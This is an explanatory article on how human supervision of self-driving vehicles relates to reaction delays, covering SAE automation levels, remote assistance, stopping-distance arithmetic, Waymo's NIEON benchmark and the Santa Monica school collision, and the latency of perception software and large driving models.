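# Real-time decisions in self-driving vehicles and the delays of human supervision

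## What supervising an automated vehicle can mean

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which computers do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating, using data from cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Carmakers sell private cars with more limited forms of this technology, and several companies sell taxi rides with nobody at the wheel. Those taxis still have someone at a screen, perhaps in another city, ready to help when the software cannot work out what to do.

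Some hazards leave only tenths of a second to start braking, and a person needs longer than that just to notice them. Does this kind of human supervision delay the vehicle's reaction in such cases?

Human supervision mostly does not delay emergency braking, because the usual designs do not put a person between the sensor and the brake. But "a human in the loop" can mean at least five different jobs, and in some of them a slow response matters a great deal. A driver who looks up too late is a different problem from a taxi that blocks a junction until somebody answers its call. To tell such cases apart, we need to know who is watching the road and what kind of decision the person has to make.

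### Who watches the road

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere a person could). The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 is the one that matters for delay.

At Level 2, which SAE labels partial automation and most people know as driver assistance, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road. According to SAE's summary chart, as printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that person is still the driver ("you are driving"), even with their feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly.

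From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system, hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions, and nobody has to watch the road. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the person in the seat must still take the wheel when the vehicle issues a takeover request. The system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If the trip cannot go on, the system must be able to bring the vehicle by itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. SAE International adds that a manufacturer may design a Level 4 vehicle not to allow a human takeover "in order to reduce crash risk", which implies that a takeover can be more dangerous than leaving the system in control.

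Marketing departments have tried to place products between the levels. The chair of the SAE committee, interviewed in the same issue of Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, rejected "Level 2-Plus" outright because the person in the seat is either a driver, someone on call, or a passenger.

The automation levels describe the role that the design gives a person, not what the person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is negligent but is still the driver. The levels also apply to the feature in use rather than to the car. In Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish account of crash reports filed with the US road safety regulator, Tesla's Cybercab appears both as a driverless Level 4 taxi and as a Level 2 test car with a test driver at the wheel.

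### Five jobs for a person

A **safety driver** has a task similar to that of a driver using driver assistance, but is a trained employee watching a system that is still being tested. The system's makers intend it to drive alone but do not yet trust it to. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". British trials have typically put a safety driver and a test assistant in each vehicle. *Remote operation of CAVs*, from the UK transport research organisation TRL, examined what doing both jobs remotely would require.

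Conditional automation relies on a **person on call**. A European glossary entry, FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), requires this person to be qualified to drive and "receptive" to both takeover requests and evident failures of the vehicle. Until one of these occurs, the person does not have to pay attention to the road. SAE International gives the example of a system that drives in motorway traffic jams and meets a crash scene it cannot handle. The system issues a takeover request, and the person takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage.

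The other two jobs are done remotely. The commonly used definitions come from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) reproduces them. A **remote assistant** supplies information or advice when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant might confirm a proposed path, identify an object the software failed to classify, or temporarily relax a driving rule. The system keeps driving throughout. A **remote driver** does some or all of the driving in real time over a network, including the steering and braking.

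Koopman, who has long worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes such a clean line between the two remote jobs in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. He argues that what matters is whether the remote person's decision can hurt somebody, not whether that person has a steering wheel. Remote assistants may have to judge whether a light is red, whether a vague shape is a pedestrian, or whether a vehicle can safely move after a crash. In January 2024, a Waymo taxi went through a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction. Koopman is surely right that remote assistants affect safety. The distinction is still useful for studying delay, though, because the operator's error was the command itself, and sending it sooner would not have helped.

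### Three timescales of driving

Driving involves decisions on very different timescales. The consortium defines steering within a lane and braking for an emerging hazard as operational functions, with a timescale of milliseconds. Choosing a lane, accepting a gap in traffic and overtaking are tactical functions, which take seconds. Strategic decisions, the level above these, concern the purpose of the trip and the route. SAE International excludes them from the driving task.

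Control decisions must be made in fractions of a second and manoeuvre decisions in seconds, but decisions about routes and rules can usually take tens of seconds or more. Suppose a lorry has broken down across a lane and the only way past is over a solid line. A vehicle that has stopped in a safe place loses little if the decision whether to cross takes half a minute.

People react more slowly than a vehicle's control system. According to the French Ministry for Transportation, a driver takes about one second on average to decide to react to danger, and a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 14 metres in that time. Yet three of the five jobs require the person to act on this timescale.

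| Role | Watches the road throughout? | Timescale on which the person must act |
|---|---|---|
| Driver using driver assistance | Yes | Control |
| Safety driver | Yes | Control |
| Person on call (conditional automation) | No | Manoeuvres, starting from a takeover request |
| Remote assistant | No, responds to particular events | Manoeuvres, and questions of route and rule |
| Remote driver | Yes, over a video link while driving | Control, with network delay on top |

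The French Ministry for Transportation likewise associates remote driving with operational functions and remote assistance with tactical ones. These categories describe the kind of decision, not how quickly it is made. A remote assistant who spends twenty seconds choosing a lane is still making a tactical decision. Whether the delay matters depends on whether the vehicle is moving and what is approaching from behind.

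### Where the time can go

Supervision can add delay in three ways. Each needs separate evidence, though people tend to treat them as one.

**The vehicle waits for a person's approval before acting.** Most people who worry about a human in the loop imagine software that has detected a child in the road but can't brake until someone gives permission. The standard arrangements are designed to prevent this. SAE International counts crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system's work at Levels 3 to 5. Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, falls outside the levels because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, as summarised by the French Ministry for Transportation, forbid the remote operator to drive and require the system to keep driving while the operator intervenes.

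French law counts acknowledging a manoeuvre that the system proposes as a form of remote intervention. A vehicle set up to wait for that acknowledgement before it pulls out around a parked van does delay its action for a person. To show that the delay did harm, an investigator needs the vehicle's own logs showing when the software had the right action ready, when the vehicle carried it out, and what happened in between. A company's crash total doesn't include these details.

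**The person is expected to rescue the vehicle but acts too late.** Here the system acts without waiting for the person, who is the last safeguard if it does the wrong thing or nothing. The worst case is a silent failure, an error that the system does not detect, so it neither warns anyone nor requests help. Only someone already watching can catch it. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that measure how long people take to notice, understand and act, compared with the time that real hazards leave, and from investigations of crashes in which a person was supposed to step in.

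When a supervisor intervenes too late to prevent a crash, the supervision did not necessarily cause the harm, because the vehicle would have crashed anyway with the same software and no supervisor. Supervision can make matters worse if a clumsy takeover spoils a response that the system would have got right, or if the company deployed a weaker system because a supervisor was there to catch its mistakes. Establishing either requires comparing the outcome with what the vehicle would have done alone.

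**The vehicle stands still until somebody answers.** Some of this waiting is deliberate. Under the European rules, a vehicle that has brought itself to a minimal risk condition may leave it only after its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Waiting becomes a problem when the answer is slow to arrive. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped at unlit traffic lights while the remote support service was overloaded. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day, and one ambulance held up for 40 minutes. Collision injury figures would reflect little of this, because stationary taxis rarely hit anything. The useful records are the length of each stop, the time each request spent in the queue, and the logs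 of the ambulance and fire crews who found the road blocked.

Waiting can also be the right thing to do. Koopman describes a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco that had struck a pedestrian. The vehicle alerted its remote centre but did not wait for a reply. Its software had misread the crash, so it began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Pausing would have been safer, but Koopman points out that it would not have guaranteed a good outcome, since a remote operator who missed the signs could have approved the same manoeuvre.

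### Who supervises what in late 2026

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, runs driverless taxis on city streets with support from remote assistants. Potter reports that it serves 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), citing the company, reports 13 in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. A November recall of about 4,500 vehicles gives an idea of the fleet's size. It followed 11 cases since the start of October in which the recalled vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

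Those incursions changed how Waymo supervises its vehicles on freeways. California barred the company's driverless vehicles from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, that freeway testing continues with "trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel". These specialists are safety drivers. Waymo also uses them in new territory. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes a launch that begins with mapping and specialist drivers at the wheel. The same company may therefore use remote assistants for its taxis on city streets and safety drivers in its test cars on nearby freeways.

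Tesla uses even more of the roles. Its private cars offer a supervised driving feature, which is driver assistance. Its taxis in Texas and Florida carry no safety employee, and Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the company's figure of 3.1 million miles driven that way between 22 January and 18 October. The crash count in the same company report includes cases in which a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control of it, so Tesla evidently has some form of remote driving as well as remote assistance. Its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a safety driver, which TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) attributes to California's rules.

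Texas had 42 registered Tesla autonomous vehicles in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but it did not make clear whether the total includes supervised miles, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. If it does not, the fleet drove more than twice as far without a safety employee in about six weeks as it had in the previous nine months. The figure should not serve as a measure of driverless experience until Tesla explains what it includes.

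Amazon's Zoox taxis and Tesla's production Cybercab have no steering wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* reports that federal regulators granted Zoox an exemption to charge for rides in such vehicles in Las Vegas. A passenger who sees something going wrong has no brake pedal to press and must rely on the vehicle's own fallback or on whoever is at the remote centre.

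One arrangement in freight fits none of the five jobs. Aurora, an American company that automates heavy lorries, began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the lorry manufacturer's request, but maintained that the observer would not drive. By 2025, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide were running taxis with nobody at the wheel in several large Chinese cities, with support from remote staff.

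## How much time a hazard leaves

Whether any of these people can help in an emergency depends first on how long it lasts. Two short formulas give a good estimate of that time when a vehicle is approaching something in its path.

### Stopping distance and impact speed

A vehicle travels some distance while its driver, human or computer, is still reacting, and some more while it brakes. At speed v and with reaction time t, the first part is vt. If the brakes then slow the vehicle at a steady rate a, it needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over those seconds is half of v, so it covers v²/(2a). Adding the two parts gives

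stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Doubling the speed doubles the reaction part but quadruples the braking part.

Sometimes the obstacle is closer than that. Each metre of braking takes 2a off the square of the speed, so a vehicle with only a distance D available hits the obstacle at

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(D − vt))

If D is shorter than vt, the vehicle arrives before it has begun to brake and hits at full speed.

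If a car is travelling at 30 mph and a person is standing 20 metres ahead, a driver who reacts in 0.2 seconds stops after 15.5 metres. A driver who takes one second to react hits the person at 21 mph, and one who takes 2.5 seconds hits the person at 30 mph, before braking. These figures assume hard braking on a dry road, which slows the car by 7 metres per second every second (7 m/s²).

The table below assumes the same braking. In the last column, the obstacle is exactly where the car would have stopped, but the driver takes one second longer to react.

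| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.2 s reaction | 1 s reaction | 2.5 s reaction | Distance added by one more second | Impact speed when one second late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 5.6 m | 11.7 m | 23.1 m | 7.6 m | 17 mph |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 15.5 m | 26.3 m | 46.4 m | 13.4 m | 30 mph |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 66.1 m | 89.4 m | 133.0 m | 29.1 m | 45 mph |

At the two lower speeds, the car covers the whole braking distance during a one-second delay, so it crashes without slowing at all. At 65 mph the braking distance is much longer, so a driver who brakes a second late still slows the car to 45 mph before it crashes.

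Even a very short delay in braking can cause a collision. If a car traveling at speed v could just stop in time with deceleration a, braking s seconds late makes it hit at √(2avs), as long as that is below v. Because of the square root, the first tenth of a second of delay adds more to the impact speed than any later tenth. With that delay, a car that was doing 17 mph hits at 7 mph, and a car that was doing 65 mph hits at 14 mph.

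Engineers often express urgency as **time to collision**, the gap to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It is the time left if nobody changes speed or course. A car doing 65 mph, 30 metres behind a lorry doing 45 mph, has a time to collision of 3.4 seconds. If the lorry brakes, the gap closes faster and the car has less time than that.

Braking alone can prevent a crash with a stationary obstacle only if the time to collision is at least t + v/(2a), which is the stopping distance divided by the speed. Here t is the reaction time, v is the speed and a is the deceleration. The braking term, v/(2a), is about half a second at 17 mph, one second at 30 mph and two seconds at 65 mph. A driver who reacts in one second therefore needs to see the obstacle about 1.5, 2 or 3 seconds ahead at those speeds. Someone who first has to take back the wheel needs longer.

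### Why one reaction time misleads

The formulas treat reaction time as a fixed number. That is a reasonable simplification for a computer but a poor one for people.

Much of the older research on drivers' reactions comes from experiments in which people knew what to respond to, such as a sound or a brake light. Drivers in traffic are not told what to respond to. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) points out that it is often unclear when to "start the clock" on a reaction, and that traditional estimates of reaction time are too long for hazards that develop suddenly and too short for those that develop gradually.

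A driver following a car that brakes hard on an open motorway has little to interpret. The driver sees the brake lights and the car ahead getting closer, and brakes. Suppose instead that a car approaches from a side road where it should give way. It is in plain view for several seconds, but for most of that time it looks like any other car about to slow down. The driver on the main road has no reason to react until it becomes clear that the other car isn't slowing, which happens gradually.

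Drivers take even longer to respond in head-on conflicts. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), which draws on simulator and real-world driving data, describes a "stimulus–wait–response" pattern. How long drivers wait depends on the time remaining, how uncertain the situation is and how much room they have to escape. A driver who sees an oncoming car drift over the centre line may be waiting sensibly to see whether it drifts back, not reacting slowly, since swerving too early could itself cause a crash.

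When an automated vehicle begins to drift or brakes a little late, whoever is supervising it has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether it is about to correct itself.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo has built a model of a reference driver on these ideas and tests its software against it. The model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A conflict here is a situation where someone must brake or swerve urgently to avoid a collision.

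NIEON times a driver's response from the first surprising evidence. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) defines surprise as a violation of expectations about something outside the car, such as another road user's behaviour. A brake light ahead is surprising on an empty motorway but not on the approach to a red light. As more evidence comes in, the driver's belief that something is wrong grows until it is strong enough to trigger braking or steering.

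To turn this into numbers, Waymo's researchers took 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving, all involving unimpaired drivers who had their eyes on the road. For each, they marked when the first surprising evidence appeared and when the closing gap had become unmistakable. They called the interval between these moments the ramp-up time, and fitted a straight line:

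response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The model predicts that a driver will start braking after 0.63 seconds if all the evidence arrives at once, including the time to move a foot to the pedal, and after about 1.6 seconds if the evidence builds over two seconds. The correlation between ramp-up time (how long the evidence takes to build) and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the sample. The model describes a tendency among attentive drivers but only weakly predicts how any one of them would have responded.

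The model also has to specify how the driver brakes. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such reference drivers, NIEON's braking builds up at a constant rate until it reaches a maximum. The modelled driver can also steer to avoid the hazard.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports the main published test, whose results Waymo first released in 2022. The test simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move with either Waymo's software or NIEON. A conflict arose in 16 of the simulations. NIEON avoided 62.5% of those collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

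The software avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10, a small difference in a small set of cases. The injury result is more persuasive because the software left a lower injury risk than NIEON in every simulated conflict. But both results come from simulations of an earlier version of the software, based on crashes in one city.

An obvious objection is that Waymo wrote the test its own product has to pass. Scanlon and the three listed coauthors all worked for Waymo. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company also sets how strict the test is by choosing NIEON's response time, which is much like choosing how quick a human opponent will be. A difference of a few tenths of a second can determine whether a simulated car stops in time or hits something.

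Academic work in this area is not fully separate from Waymo either. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents a later model of human drivers, lists four contributors employed by Waymo and Waymo funding for Delft University of Technology in its competing-interests statement.

To Waymo's credit, it published its method and chose a demanding benchmark. Waymo says a driver who is always this alert "simply does not exist in the human population". The average motorist, who is sometimes distracted by a phone, would have been easier to beat. The bigger problem is that NIEON's definition covers where drivers look and whether they are sleepy or intoxicated, but not how fast they chose to approach. A collision in January 2026 showed why approach speed matters.

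### The Santa Monica collision

In March, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary facts about a Waymo taxi's collision with a student in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January, the taxi was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of the crash.

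Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car by its right rear door, went towards its front and quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and the large SUV ahead. The taxi braked but struck her near its front-right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, became involved only after the impact. The assistant called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the taxi waited for human input before it braked.

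Five days after the crash, Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

By the impact-speed formula, a car braking steadily at 7 m/s² takes 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. At 17 mph, it covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its taxi began braking roughly 0.3 seconds before an attentive person would have, which is plausible, though part of the difference may lie in how quickly the modelled driver presses the pedal. The taxi would have braked for about 0.7 seconds, which gives a person in Michigan no realistic chance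 to notice the child, decide and reply.

Outsiders had little way to check the claim. The NTSB's preliminary facts do not include an impact speed, and The Robot Report called the 14 mph figure difficult to verify because Waymo had not released video. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted the video because it would show what the girl was doing before she emerged, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

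### What a more cautious approach would have changed

Even if Waymo's figures are right, they may measure the wrong thing. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the fair comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks, and that NIEON only measures what happens once the child can be seen. A child stepping out between cars at school drop-off is not unusual. He makes the same criticism about a collision six days earlier, when a Zoox taxi hit an opening car door and Zoox called the crash unavoidable. A careful driver who notices somebody sitting in a parked car might slow down or move over before the door opens.

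Quick reflexes alone do not make a driver safe. Koopman told Axios that young drivers react faster than old ones but have much worse safety records.

The numbers from Santa Monica support him. A car braking at 7 m/s² and still moving at 6 mph needs only another half metre to stop. With the same reaction time and brakes, the taxi would have gained about that much distance by starting from 16 mph instead of 17. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have stopped before reaching her. A human driver who began braking 0.3 seconds later could also have stopped in time if they had approached at about 12 mph.

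These rough estimates rely on Waymo's speeds and assume that the car braked steadily and was the same distance away when the girl came into view. They also leave out the chance that a slower car, arriving slightly later, would have missed her altogether. She came from the taxi's left and it struck her with its right-hand side, so she had nearly crossed in front of it.

By the same arithmetic, the taxi also does better than a faster human driver. If it had been travelling at the permitted 25 mph and had reacted identically, it would have hit her at more than 20 mph. Koopman's careful driver, like NIEON, is an ideal. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones and many people do not.

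It is also unclear whether the taxi had already slowed down for the school. Koopman said he did not know, but assumed it had not because Waymo would probably have mentioned it. The taxi may have been driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone out of caution, or because it was still picking up speed after its turn. Within days, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution", given the time of day and the other children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

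Whatever NHTSA concludes, slowing down before the girl appeared would have gained more time than reacting faster afterwards. Even an instant reaction would only remove the vt part of the stopping distance, which is 1.5 metres at 17 mph for a driver that reacts in 0.2 seconds. Driving more slowly shortens both that part and the braking distance for every hazard on the street, including those no sensor can detect yet.

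A human supervisor could help with this kind of caution, because it doesn't require a split-second decision. Koopman suggested to Axios that a careful driver might have taken a different route. School hours are known in advance, so people at Waymo could decide the day before to keep taxis off that street at drop-off time, or to cap their speed there.

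## How the vehicle gets from sensing to braking

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 18 metres in front of an automated taxi travelling at 30 mph. The taxi can brake without human approval, but it doesn't slow down immediately because its sensors have to detect the pedestrian, its software has to work out what is happening, and its brakes have to build up force.

### Adding up the delay

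The first delay comes before any computing. A camera takes separate pictures and a spinning lidar sweeps its beam around the car, so a pedestrian who appears just after one picture or sweep will not show up until the next. *COLA* (2023), a study of delays in Level 4 driving software, treats this wait as part of the vehicle's reaction time:

reaction time = wait for the next frame + computing time + stall time

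Stall time occurs when a new frame (one picture or sweep) arrives while the computer is still processing an older one. The camera in the study's example delivers 30 frames a second, so the wait for the next frame is at most 33 milliseconds (ms). At 10 frames a second, the wait can last 100 ms and averages 50 ms.

The software then runs four steps in order. Detection finds and labels the objects in the frame. Tracking matches each object with the same object in earlier frames, which reveals its speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and planning selects a response, such as braking hard or steering around them.

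*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) timed these jobs on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. Together the jobs took 122 ms on average, including the time to pass data between the separate parts of the software. The sensors supplied just under ten frames a second. The measurement began after the sensors had captured the scene and ended with the decision, so the 122 ms excludes the wait for a frame and the braking itself.

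The decision travels as an electronic command to an actuator, which turns it into braking force. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to measure an automated vehicle's stopping distance from the moment that command is sent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. In a car with a pedal, the measurement starts when a foot presses it. Either way, the test excludes any delay before that point, so a vehicle with slow software could still pass. The proposal also affects human supervision, because vehicles without manual controls would need on-board systems to control the brakes and could not rely solely on commands from outside.

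The table below adds the steps together. It assumes that braking force grows steadily over 150 ms, which adds about as much stopping distance as waiting 75 ms and then braking fully. It also assumes that the software checks a second frame before braking hard and that, in the slow case, the first frame stalls for 100 ms.

| Step | Ordinary case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next frame | 50 ms | 100 ms | Ten frames a second |
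| Stall behind an older frame | 0 ms | 100 ms | Assumption |
| Detection, tracking, prediction and planning | 122 ms | 122 ms | Autoware average |
| Second frame to confirm | 100 ms | 100 ms | Assumption |
| Brakes build up force | 75 ms | 75 ms | Assumption |
| **Total** | **347 ms** | **497 ms** | |

If the taxi brakes at 7 m/s², as in the earlier examples, it stops after 17.5 metres in the ordinary case, half a metre short of the pedestrian. In the slow case, braking starts 0.15 seconds later and the taxi hits the pedestrian at about 10 mph.

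A commercial robotaxi may well respond faster than this estimate, which is based on one open-source program and some assumptions. Still, the ordinary total fits Waymo's figures for the Santa Monica collision. Those figures give the taxi a lead of about 0.3 seconds over the modelled driver, who needs at least 0.63 seconds to respond. This implies that the taxi responded in a third of a second or a little more.

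### Why the slowest cases matter most

Individual frames can take far longer than the 122 ms average. In its experiments, *COLA* found a strong correlation between latency and safety and identified tail latency, the delay in the small share of cases that are slowest, as the key factor.

Frames that take unusually long to process tend to come when a hazard is more likely. A junction full of cyclists and pedestrians gives the software many more objects to track than an empty road does, so computing can take longest where someone is most likely to step out. If slow frames came at random, they would seldom coincide with a hazard. At ten frames a second, a delay that affects one frame in a thousand occurs about once every 100 seconds, while an emergency lasts only a second or two.

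Processing some frames quickly does not make up for processing others slowly. A 50 ms delay in braking may be enough to cause a collision, and a taxi can't offset that risk by braking 50 ms sooner for another pedestrian it would have stopped for anyway.

Engineers therefore want delays to be predictable as well as short. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that many algorithms from academic research were not written with strict deadlines in mind. For example, some request memory while they are running, which can take an unpredictable amount of time. Even recording the software's data, which investigators need to find out where a delay arose, can use enough computing power to interfere with the driving.

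Good programming makes stalls rarer but can't rule them out, so a vehicle needs a backup. In one common method, the main computer regularly signals that it is still working, and a second computer takes over if the signal stops. Another method uses a separate emergency-braking program that only checks whether something solid is in the vehicle's path and brakes if the gap is closing too fast. Because this program has so little to compute, it can run at a fixed pace on its own processor while the main software is stuck.

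Waymo's vehicles have redundant computers and brakes that can stop the vehicle safely if the primary system fails, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Zoox combines several braking technologies with an independent emergency brake.

These backups have their own delay, because the second computer has to wait in case the first one's signal is only late. They also protect much better against a computer that stalls than against one that produces a wrong result. If the first computer misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, a second one running the same software on the same sensor data will probably do the same.

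### Waiting for a second look

The total in the worked example includes 100 ms to check the detection against a second frame. Without this check, the vehicle would brake sooner for the pedestrian, but it would also brake unnecessarily far more often.

If software processing ten frames a second reported a nonexistent obstacle in one frame out of a thousand, a taxi that braked for every report would brake for no reason about every 100 seconds. If the errors were independent, requiring the obstacle to appear in two successive frames would reduce that to about once in 28 hours of driving, and requiring three would reduce it to about once in three years.

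When the pedestrian is real, a car at 30 mph travels another 1.3 metres during each extra frame the software waits for. Each extra frame is also another chance to miss the pedestrian. Software that detects a real pedestrian in nine frames out of ten has only a 73% chance of detecting them in three frames in a row.

Extra frames help less in practice than this calculation suggests, because the errors are not independent. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably still look like one a tenth of a second later. Lorry drivers have told US regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends set off their automatic brakes, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. The regulators have also been investigating certain Freightliner lorries since 2023, after 18 complaints that they braked with no obstacle on the road. Some of those lorries stopped completely in a traffic lane.

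A vehicle can avoid part of the trade-off by braking gently when it first detects an object and hard once another frame confirms it. The software can also require less evidence when an object is very close. Uber's test cars used a cruder method in 2018, withholding emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard.

### Test drivers hurt by hard braking

Braking too readily can injure the people inside. In 2026, TechCrunch reviewed injury records that employers had sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that the review found at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

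Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries for 2025, mostly from hard braking. BGR reports that one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a braking event with no explanation in the records. In at least two other cases there was also no clear reason for the braking, so the software may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there. Zoox drivers described cars stopping for nonexistent road debris, and some told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

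Not all 24 injuries resulted from false alarms. According to SlashGear, one Waymo test driver missed 175 days of work after the car braked hard for children in its path, which may have been the right response. Another was hurt when the steering wheel moved suddenly and bent his hand. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* adds that some of the Waymo incidents took place in service depots. At Zoox, the vehicle's protection against internal faults caused some hard stops by shutting down the automated system completely, which the company calls a "nogo" event.

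The injuries increased as the companies drove more test miles, so a higher count does not prove that the software got worse. Waymo pointed to tens of millions of miles with human operators, and Zoox called its injuries minimal compared with the millions of miles it had tested. Neither reply includes a rate that outsiders can check, which would require the number of miles the same vehicles drove in the same period.

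These records don't include passengers, because companies report only workers' injuries to OSHA. A 2025 Zoox recall is some evidence of a wider problem, though. Zoox recalled its vehicles after NHTSA investigated abrupt braking that had led to crashes, and the company says it fixed the defect.

### Large models and small controllers

Some newer driving software takes much longer to reach a decision. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, can reason about the scene in words, and then produces a path for the car. Researchers hope such models will cope better with unusual situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. But they are slow because they are large and generate their reasoning one word fragment at a time.

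*FlashDrive* (2026) measured 717 ms per decision for Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a single powerful graphics processor. Waymo's modelled driver could already be braking by then. *FlashDrive* cut the time to 151 ms, partly by reusing work from overlapping video frames and from the previous decision. *AutoMoT* (2026) compares its own model with several others. The last column of the table below shows how far a car travels at 30 mph while each model computes.

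| Model | Time per decision | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10,518 ms | 141 m |
| OpenEMMA | 7,683 ms | 103 m |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1,072 ms | 14 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 717 ms | 9.6 m |
| SimLingo | 430 ms | 5.8 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | 151 ms | 2.0 m |
| AutoMoT | 117 ms | 1.6 m |

The ranking is only approximate, because the hardware behind some of the figures is unknown. None of them includes the brakes.

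Another way to save time is to pair the large model with a small one. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a large model updates its interpretation of the scene five times a second and stores the result. A much smaller model, with 337 million parameters, uses the stored result to choose an action 20 times a second, without waiting for the large model to finish.

*AutoMoT* uses the same idea to reduce its time per action from 117 to 37 ms. The car can issue a new action that quickly, but the reasoning behind that action may be older and may not account for a new event.

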